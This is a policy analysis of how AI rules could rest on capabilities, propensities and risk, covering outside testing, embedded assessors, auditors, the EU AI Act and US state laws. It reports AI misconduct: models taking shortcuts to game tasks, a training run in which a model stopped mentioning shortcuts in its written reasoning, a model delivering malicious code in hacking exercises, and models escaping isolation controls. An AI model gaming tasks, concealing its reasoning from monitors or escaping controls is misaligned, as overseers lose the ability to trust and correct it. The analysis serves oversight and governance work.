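A model's score also depends on the tools it can use during the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model correctly answered about 25 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, without tools and about 35 per cent when it could run code and search the web. A rule with a threshold of 30 per cent would have applied to GPT-5 only if the model was tested with tools.

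A good result for one behaviour may also not carry over to another. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often 20 models took shortcuts to get a high score on everyday tasks instead of doing the work as intended. The rates ran from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. GPT-6 Astra, the model before 6.2, had tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32 per cent of the simulated hacking exercises described earlier. The figures do not conflict, because they cover different versions and different kinds of misconduct, but they are a reason not to treat a low rate on everyday tasks as evidence about hacking.

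Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model over the internet also lack information they need to assess it. Hadfield gives the example of testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. An auditor can try its own prompts, but cannot see how often real users write similar ones or whether a safe answer came from the model or a separate filter. The company may also change the model after the test, or send different prompts to different models.

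Testing a model only once it is finished can also be too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

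Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For the loan agent, the conditions might be the model's version, the bank's instructions, the list of tools and the type of applicant. If the bank added a tool for reading tax returns, the accuracy result would lapse, but the result of the payment cap test could remain valid. The bank would not have to repeat every test after each change, provided that it had tested the parts separately and the new tool did not affect the cap.

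### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester who wants to know why a model did something will likely read it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a Google post on the company's safety work, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an accident that shows the limits of relying on this reasoning. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and, in one training run, mistakenly applied it to the model's written reasoning.

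Cheng (2026), in the forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

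If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | about 89 | about 80 |
| Not mentioned | about 11 | about 46 |

An inspector who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen them fall by about 10 per cent, even though the total had risen by a quarter.

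The run was small and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The written reasoning was still useful, since it revealed most of the shortcuts even at the end. If a model writes that it is taking a shortcut, that is fairly strong evidence that it took one, but reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is only weak evidence that it didn't. A regulator that relies on reasoning would therefore also need to know how the developer trained the model, which an outsider can learn only with access to training records.

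### Who should do the testing

| Tester | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | None | Its own choice, unless the law requires more |
| Government institute | What the company offers or the law compels | Does not depend on the company's sales, but often needs its cooperation | Can publish its own reports |
| Embedded outside assessor | At Anthropic, close to an employee's for one team; at OpenAI, selected models and records | Varies; METR and Transluce take no payment | Own reports, but the company can redact them |
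| Independent auditor (proposed) | Model internals, training, governance records and staff | Rules on financial ties and job moves, though the company may pay | Public summary, with a full report for the board and sometimes a regulator |
| Licensed private regulator (proposed) | Whatever it requires of its customers | Chosen and paid by the company, but answerable to government for its licence | For the licensing law to decide |

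Developers have the best access and can test a model during training, so any system of rules needs them. But they lose money when a test goes badly, a conflict of interest that a government institute does not have. The AI Security Institute, for example, disclosed an error in its own setup when it published the results of its December test.

Hadfield sees a deeper obstacle to relying on governments because most knowledge about advanced models stays inside private companies. Regulators can buy a car, crash it and interpret the result using public physics, but they cannot buy a leading model's training process, and no established science predicts how the model will behave. A law could compel companies to disclose what they know, but the institute would still need staff who could understand it.

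### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two AI companies began to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like" access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot use a veto to silence the six evaluators, although it can require some redactions. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

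Anthropic exercised its right to redact METR's November assessment of how far AI speeds up the company's research, and it redacted heavily. But METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about that evidence.

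Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has expertise and staff that a nonprofit like METR lacks, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more reason than METR to avoid a damaging report. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

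OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can read raw reasoning from a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and many records of earlier training and testing, though Transluce states that this is not employee-like access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

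OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models. If Transluce found a serious fault in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public. This is a large gap because companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

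Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo, too, may explain publicly what limited its work.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects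 to deepen the relationships.

Her criticism is persuasive when assessing a company's behavior. An assessor can check a test without reading staff messages, but those messages may be the only evidence that managers ignored a bad result. The larger weakness for legal purposes is that both companies offered this access voluntarily and set its terms. If a legal duty depends on an assessor's findings, the assessor needs a right of access that the company cannot restrict when the findings are unfavorable.

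### Independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose turning such arrangements into a profession. An auditor would check a company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly judges one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

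They recommend level 1, roughly the best of current practice, for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An audit required by law today could therefore provide a better-informed opinion, but it could not rule out deception by a determined company. The same limit will apply to the annual audits that Illinois will require of large developers from 2028.

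To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties. It would also set standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. It calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. It also proposes an oversight body with power to withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises company accountants in the United States.

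These precautions are sensible, but several contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could gain from a market in audits. The proposal also warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", the same fault critics find in standards.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private testers more power and governments more control over them. A government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The private regulator would write the detailed requirements, test its customers and penalise violations.

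In one of their examples, a private regulator could build its own AI tools and require banks to let it sample transactions automatically and check how the banks' AI systems perform. For the loan agent, the government might set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. One private regulator might then review a random sample of files each week, while a competitor might send the agent invented applications. Each would have a reason to find a method that costs banks less, as long as wrongful refusals stayed below the maximum.

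Banks might choose whichever private regulator is easiest to satisfy. Credit rating agencies, paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. To prevent this, Hadfield proposes that the government supervise private regulators, which would have to keep showing that their methods achieve the required outcome or risk losing their licences.

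In a regulatory market, the government can judge private regulators by outcomes when it can observe those outcomes. If banks overseen by one regulator wrongly refuse 0.3 per cent of applicants and banks overseen by another wrongly refuse 0.6 per cent, officials can detect the difference with a sample of their own and act on it. Hadfield's example of a criterion for biological weapons is that a model must not raise the risk of a non-state group developing one above the risk from existing tools. Decades might pass without an attack under either a careful or a careless regulator, so the government would have to judge regulators by the quality of their tests. That requires the expertise it hoped the regulators would supply. Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to frequent, measurable harms than to rare catastrophes.

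### Whether tests bring standards back

All of these testers need an agreed method. Hadfield points out that governments have been unable to specify how developers should test models for dangerous behaviour or what result is acceptable. They have not done so even for bias, which researchers have long had ways to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both note that no standards exist for embedded assessments. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A law based on capability, behaviour or risk would therefore create more work for standards bodies, and some of the same companies would want to join the committees.

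Defenders of these criteria can reply that standards would play a smaller part, because a standard can define the measurement while the law sets the limit. In England, for example, the drink-driving statute sets the limit at 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, and technical specifications govern the devices that measure it.

For the loan agent, a standard could specify how many refusals to review, how to choose them and what to do when two reviewers disagree. Following the standard would show only that the bank had measured its rate of wrongful refusals properly. The bank would still be breaking the law if that rate exceeded the legal limit.

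Even if the law sets the limit and a technical standard sets only the test method, the method can affect the result as much as the limit does. Suppose 1,000 reliable self-employed people apply. The agent wrongly refuses 20 of them, and another 180 give up after it asks for payslips they do not have. The rate of wrongful refusals is 2 per cent if the standard counts only formal refusals, and 20 per cent if it also counts people who gave up. With a legal limit of 5 per cent, the agent would pass only if the standard left out the people who gave up.

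Whoever sets the limit should therefore also define the harm. Hadfield similarly suggests that the government could choose one of the many conflicting statistical measures of bias and set its threshold. The committee would then decide only matters such as sample sizes and record formats, where its members' technical knowledge is most useful and their values matter least.

The committee has no settled way to measure some criteria, such as the risk that a model would try to escape human control. A legislator who set a numerical limit on that risk would have no way to check whether a system met it. Until a settled measure exists, the law can require developers to admit outside testers and disclose the testers' findings, but it cannot sensibly treat passing their tests as proof of safety.

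## Putting the criteria into the EU AI Act and US state laws

Several rules on AI already depend on what a system can do, how it tends to behave, what it can reach or what harm it may cause. The European Commission can extend some of these rules without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, which changes the parts of a law that the legislators have opened to change. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend to six. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text as amended in July 2026.

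### Designating a model by its autonomy, tools and reach

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model that stays under the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. To judge whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, it must consider the evidence in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training computation;
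- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how readily the model learns new tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has access to;
- the model's reach, meaning its number of registered end-users and its effect on the EU market. The Act presumes a high effect once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

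The annex gives these criteria no weights and does not specify how many a model must meet. The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used about a third of the threshold amount of computation. If it broke into test networks as reliably as its larger rival, worked for days without help and had 12,000 European business customers, the Commission would have a good case for designating it. A translation program with the same number of customers would meet the presumption about market effect but would otherwise have little in common with the most advanced models. This flexibility makes the annex harder to evade than a compute threshold, but also harder for developers to apply to their own models in advance.

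The list does not include propensities, such as how often a model avoids monitoring during tests. The Commission could try to add this one, since it may amend the annex by "specifying and updating the criteria". A developer could object that this is a new criterion, not an update, and that a model's tendencies are irrelevant to whether its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The Commission could more easily defend treating the ability to avoid monitoring as one of the capabilities to evaluate.

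Designation also applies only to the model, not to what customers build with it. If a customer connects the model to a payment system the developer never offered, the evidence may not cover the most dangerous tool.

### Changing the compute threshold and adding benchmarks

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when technical progress makes it necessary, and to supplement them with benchmarks and indicators. The compute threshold in the July 2026 text is still 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could raise or lower it, or add a test of ability. For example, it might treat success on a simulated network such as The Last Ones as an indicator of high-impact capabilities, which would cover a small model that hacks well.

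The article permits changes only so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A hacking benchmark would fit this definition only until ordinary models could pass it. Legislators would probably have to amend the definition to create a fixed capability threshold.

### High-risk uses under Articles 6 and 7

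For AI systems, as distinct from models, the Commission's main power is in Article 7, which lets it add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III or modify those already there. It has to show that the new use is at least as risky as the listed ones. The factors it must take into account include:

- how far the system acts autonomously, and whether a person can override a decision that may lead to harm;
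- how many people the harm could affect, and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group;
- whether those people can realistically opt out of the result;
- how easily anyone can correct or reverse the result;
- the likely benefits of the system, and the protection that other EU laws already give.

These factors would suit a rule based on how agents act on the world. But Article 7 also requires a new use to belong to one of the eight areas already in Annex III, such as education, employment or essential services. The invoice assistant described earlier, which gained access to a company's bank account, may act alone and make payments that nobody can recover. But paying a company's bills belongs to none of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add it. Parliament and the Council would have to create a new area. The Commission reviews the list every year, and by 2 August 2028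 it must report on whether the Act needs more areas.

Lending to small companies is a better candidate. The relevant area is access to essential private services, and only the entry on credit scoring is limited to natural persons. The Commission would still need evidence that refusing credit to a small business harms people's rights about as much as the uses already on the list.

Any use added under Article 7 goes in the same tier as all the others, so the Commission cannot use that article to impose heavier duties on more autonomous systems. Article 43(6) is a partial substitute because it lets the Commission require assessment by a notified body for uses that now rely on the developer's internal control. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough staff. It could begin with systems that grant credit without human approval,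 although the Act is unclear about whether the Commission may single out some systems within a listed use.

Article 6(3) lowers duties for systems with little influence. It exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The developer makes this judgement, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. If an authority finds that the developer misclassified the system to avoid the rules, the developer faces a fine. The Commission can add or remove exemptions where it has "concrete and reliable evidence". For example, it could remove the exemption for preparatory tasks if studies showed that staff nearly always accept what such systems prepare.

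### Common specifications and guidelines

The Commission could use its power to write common specifications to bring some of the test methods from the previous section into the Act. The missed deadlines satisfy one of the two conditions in Article 41, so the Commission would only have to conclude that no standard on the same requirement is likely soon. It could then, for instance, specify how a bank should sample its agent's refusals and require the bank to count applicants who gave up as well as those the agent refused.

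Common specifications add detail to existing duties. They cannot bring a new kind of system under the Act, and they would need the support of member states' representatives in a committee. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so it cannot meet the conditions for using common specifications instead. It would first have to request standards from the standards bodies and wait for them to refuse or fail.

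Guidelines are quicker. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act, including on what counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Commission could state that giving an agent the power to make payments normally qualifies. A developer could avoid repeated assessments by planning for the change at the start and testing the agent up to a stated payment limit, like the upper limits on permissions discussed earlier. The guidelines would not bind courts, but most companies would probably follow them.

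### Harm from systems that comply

Article 82 is where the Act most clearly puts risk above compliance. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the company to remove the risk, even if the company followed a harmonised standard. Under Article 81, if an authority acts against a system that does not comply, and the fault lies in the harmonised standard, the Commission must begin the procedure for challenging that standard.

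To find such risks, authorities can also examine the developer's documentation, training data and testing data, and can demand source code if other methods have proved insufficient. Under Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can ask for a technical test of the system if the documents are not enough to show whether someone has broken the law.

This power could do much of what critics of standards want, but it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, and authorities will mostly use it after something has gone wrong. An authority with few engineers may never find a harm that the documents do not mention.

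### The sources of risk in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes the fullest use of the criteria. Its chapter on safety and security, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, concerns only models with systemic risk. Appendix 1 of that chapter divides the sources of systemic risk into three groups:

| Group | Examples from the appendix |
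|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive hacking; helping people to acquire weapons; deceiving people; operating autonomously; long-term planning; evading human oversight; automating AI research; using tools |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; "lawlessness"; resisting changes to its goals; colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools and physical systems; the level of human oversight; how the developer releases the model; how easily someone could remove its safeguards; the number of users |

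"Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. This comes close to law-following AI, but the appendix lists lawlessness as something to examine and doesn't place a legal duty on the model. The appendix also lists a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

Companies that sign this chapter have to use the list in a sequence of steps:

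1. They identify the systemic risks that their model could create, taking the three groups into account. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. They write scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm.
3. They evaluate the model, gather other information and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
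4. They compare the result with risk tiers that they have defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and depend on capabilities, and may also include propensities or estimates of risk.
5. They decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it is not, they must reduce it before going ahead with development or release.
6. They report the analysis to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They also have to involve independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

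A company that signs the code must therefore assess more than its model's abilities. If the model became able to use a customer's computer, the company would have to consider what access customers would give the model and how closely they would watch it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive prevention and security measures.

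The fourth step is the weakest because each company writes its own tiers. Two companies could find the same hacking ability in their models, reach different decisions, and both comply with the code. An agreed minimum of the kind Anterola and colleagues seek would fit at this step.

The code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still assess systemic risk, because Article 55 requires companies that do not follow the code to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. But the Commission can no longer make the code binding on everyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" in the EU, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission could still impose common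 rules if it judged the code inadequate, but it would have to reverse its positive assessment of 2025.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's servers and for source code. Unlike the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, the office has a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

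If a test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the office can require the developer to reduce that risk. In serious cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

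The office plans to begin with talks rather than fines. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and adds that in one important way "nothing changes in August". It plans to use formal powers if these talks do not resolve a concern. This approach makes sense while tests are immature, since the office can learn about a model without proving a violation. But the talks are private, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the office secured real changes.

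The amendments of 2026 also gave the office exclusive authority over the developer of an AI system when the same company, or another company in its group, built the underlying model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also put it in charge of supervising AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, the courts and systems that banks provide.

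The AI Office may have too few staff for this work. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 people, some of whom promote AI research and industry instead of enforcing the law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget appear inadequate. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The amended Act promises the office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process, so it guarantees no particular sum. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a single hacking test. If the AI Office wanted its own tests for four kinds of systemic risk, it would need several teams to build them, as well as lawyers to turn the results into decisions.

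### The loan agent under the EU provisions

The bank's loan agent falls under several of these provisions at once, and each leaves something out.

| Provision | Effect on the agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3): exemption for minor influence | Even the version that only advises a clerk stays high-risk, because it profiles applicants | The tier stays the same when the agent gains the power to decide and pay |
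| Article 14: human oversight | Oversight must suit the agent's risks and autonomy | No minimum time or quality for a clerk's review |
| Article 25(4): supply contracts | The AI company must agree in writing to give the bank the information and technical access it needs | The bank may not know which failures to ask about |
| Article 43(4): substantial modification | A new payment tool may require a new conformity assessment | The bank makes the first judgement about whether it does |
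| Article 86: right to an explanation | Applicants can ask what part the agent played in a refusal | People who gave up never received a decision to ask about |
| Article 82: risk despite compliance | An authority can order the bank to stop the agent from discouraging self-employed applicants | Somebody has to notice the pattern first |

The last two gaps matter most for the self-employed applicants who give up when the agent asks for payslips. They could complain to the authority under Article 85, but they would think of doing so only if they suspected that the agent had broken the Act. The Commission could narrow this gap with guidelines or common specifications that require lenders to monitor withdrawn applications.

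Supervision is also divided between the authority that supervises the bank, which checks the loan agent, and the AI Office, which checks the model underneath it. Suppose an update to the model makes the agent misread bank statements. If the bank's authority cannot get the information it needs from the AI company, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. At 1,440 applications a day, the agent could process 43,200 in that time unless the bank or the authority stopped it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division of authority could delay action against AI agents. The bank can also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, as can any company that builds on a model.

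If the AI company instead sold banks a finished loan agent, the AI Office would supervise the company as the agent's developer, and the banks' authorities would supervise how the banks used it. Applicants would face the same agent, but a different authority would supervise its design.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

The state laws cover much less than the AI Act. They apply only to developers of the most advanced models and don't cover credit scoring or job applications. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for the companies the law covers.

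| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developer with the full duties | Annual revenue above 500 million dollars | The same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Register with the state; publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
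| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to these laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. California requires large developers to describe how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

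The compute threshold in California and New York is ten times the EU's. The 200-billion-parameter model behind the loan agent took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the states' threshold. Its developer therefore has duties under the EU AI Act but none under the two states' laws.

The main criterion in California's safety framework is capability. A large developer must explain how it defines and applies thresholds for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. It must also address the risk that a model it uses internally will get around its oversight, and send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These requirements partly fill the gap that Transluce's terms with OpenAI leave on internal-only models, although the summaries go to officials, not the public.

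Large developers set their own thresholds, and California can penalise them for breaking their published frameworks. A developer can rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI's framework promised certain safeguards for a model at its Critical level, California could penalise the company for leaving them out, but not for setting that level too high. This may give developers a reason to promise less, since they can be penalised for promises they break.

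California's penalties are also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of 50 billion dollars, the maximum for one violation would be 1 million dollars, or 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the EU's limit of 3 per cent would allow a fine of 1.5 billion dollars. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may influence such a company more than California's penalty.

### Loss of control and deception as reportable incidents

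California uses propensities mainly in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Another occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

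The clause on deception is unusual because it requires a report before anyone is harmed. The developer needs to observe only the technique and its effect on the controls, so the clause also avoids the question of whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

Two incidents from 2026 show how narrow the definition is. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer would not meet the deception clause, which covers only deception against the developer, and nobody was injured. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. This looks more like a loss of control, but again nobody was injured. The deception clause could apply, depending on how the models got past the controls and whether the exercise counted as a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

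The EU's Code of Practice would cover more incidents than California's law, because its signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer, within five days. California's legislature could close part of the gap by extending the deception clause to cover deception of anyone outside the company, and by requiring companies to report a model escaping its controls even if no one is injured.

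State officials have less freedom than the Commission to update their law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but the legislature has to pass any change.

### Triggers based on the developer's size

A revenue threshold is simple to apply because officials can check a company's accounts, without testing a model or agreeing on what a dangerous ability is. A company knows whether it is over the threshold before it trains a model. The rule spares start-ups from costs that a large firm can easily afford. A developer cannot avoid it by moving a model to a subsidiary, because California counts the revenue of affiliates.

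Regulating the company and not just its models also makes sense because much of the danger depends on how a developer stores its models, monitors them during training and responds when a test goes badly. A rule for the whole company can cover these practices, which a rule for finished products would address too late.

But a company with little revenue can still train a capable model. Suppose a start-up has raised 2 billion dollars from investors, has revenue of 20 million a year and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In California it would have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical safety incidents. It would not need a safety framework or face the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers, even though its model could be as good at hacking as a large developer's. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue grew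 from 300 million to 900 million dollars during 2026 would not count as large until January 2027.

Requiring both a large model and a large company widens the gap in coverage, because a developer can avoid the full duties by falling below either threshold. Small firms can increasingly build capable systems without huge training runs by distilling a larger model or adapting one that anyone can download. A company of ten people could remove the safeguards from a downloadable model that is only months behind the leading ones, make it better at hacking and sell access to it without coming near either threshold.

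Defenders of the size rule can reply that small firms mostly follow large ones, so regulating the large firms gives society time to prepare. This argument is fair if society uses the time well, but it is weaker for systems that nobody can recall after release. A few months is also a short time to repair the software of every hospital and water company.

The EU avoids the problem for general-purpose models by classifying them as posing systemic risk regardless of the developer's size. Small firms get lower maximum fines for some violations and simpler paperwork for high-risk systems, but a start-up with a sufficiently capable model has the same basic duties as Google. States could do something similar by keeping the revenue threshold for frameworks and audits, and adding a short list of duties for any developer whose model shows dangerous abilities on a set test. Those duties might be to secure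 the model, report incidents and warn the state before releasing it for download. Somebody would have to pay for the tests, and a small firm would have little reason to volunteer for one. The state could limit the cost by testing only models that developers advertise for security work or plan to release for download.

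## Putting the criteria into the work of sector regulators

Regulators of finance, data protection, transport and medicine oversee activities, so their rules apply to anyone who does those activities, whatever the size of the company or its model. For example, a start-up whose revenue is below California's threshold for AI developers still needs state permits before its driverless cars can carry passengers there.

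*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating the uses and impacts of AI instead of its technical specifications. When a system is built for one task, an evaluator knows what counts as a right answer, which inputs to test and how to repeat the test. With a general-purpose model all three are unclear, so a rule aimed at the model has to rely on properties such as its size, which are poor proxies for most harms. Such a model becomes easier to evaluate when a bank uses it only to assess loans.

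| Activity | Existing power | Fact on which the regulator can act |
|---|---|---|
| Using personal data in the EU | Hold an organisation responsible for its system's output | How the system treats people |
| Lending to consumers in Britain | Require good outcomes for customers and hold named managers to account | Harm to customers, and how much the firm delegates to AI |
| Driving in Great Britain | Authorise a vehicle, then monitor it | Ability and behaviour, compared with a human driver's |
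| Prescribing in Utah | Approve a pilot in stages | Which drugs the AI may prescribe, and how closely a doctor checks it |
| Selling medical devices in the United States | Approve planned changes in advance | Measured performance after each change |

### Autonomy as a defence in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must use the data lawfully and fairly, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate this. Reed and colleagues explain that a controller remains responsible for what its AI agent does with people's data, however autonomous the software, because letting the agent decide how to use the data is itself a decision about the means of processing.

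The Dutch tax authority defended its fraud-scoring system by arguing that nobody had personally decided to discriminate, but this defence failed on the same grounds. One of the system's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials demanded large repayments from families, many of whom fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry supported the data protection authority's approach in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

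The case is a good precedent for outcome-based rules because the regulator had to show only what the system did to people and who had chosen to use it, not what the model was "trying" to do or whether its developer had followed a standard. The same reasoning would apply if the bank's loan agent inferred illness from clinic payments in an applicant's bank statements and began to treat it as a sign of risk. The bank could not defend itself by showing that it had never told the agent to look for illness.

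Reed and colleagues conclude that a controller should use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, in addition to having a policy of reviewing its decisions. The bank, for example, could remove medical payments from the statements before the loan agent reads them.

### How guidance softens an absolute duty

Reed and colleagues cite the enforcement policy of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which shows the gradual shift from absolute duties towards due diligence. The office uses stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe, but it can use its strongest powers at once in serious cases. It also gives credit to organisations that report their own failures, cooperate and have good accountability systems.

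Suppose the bank discovers that its agent has been discouraging self-employed applicants, then reports and corrects the problem. The bank might have to do little more than prevent a recurrence. A second bank with the same fault but no records could be fined. The applicants suffered the same harm in both cases, so the penalty depends largely on each bank's procedures.

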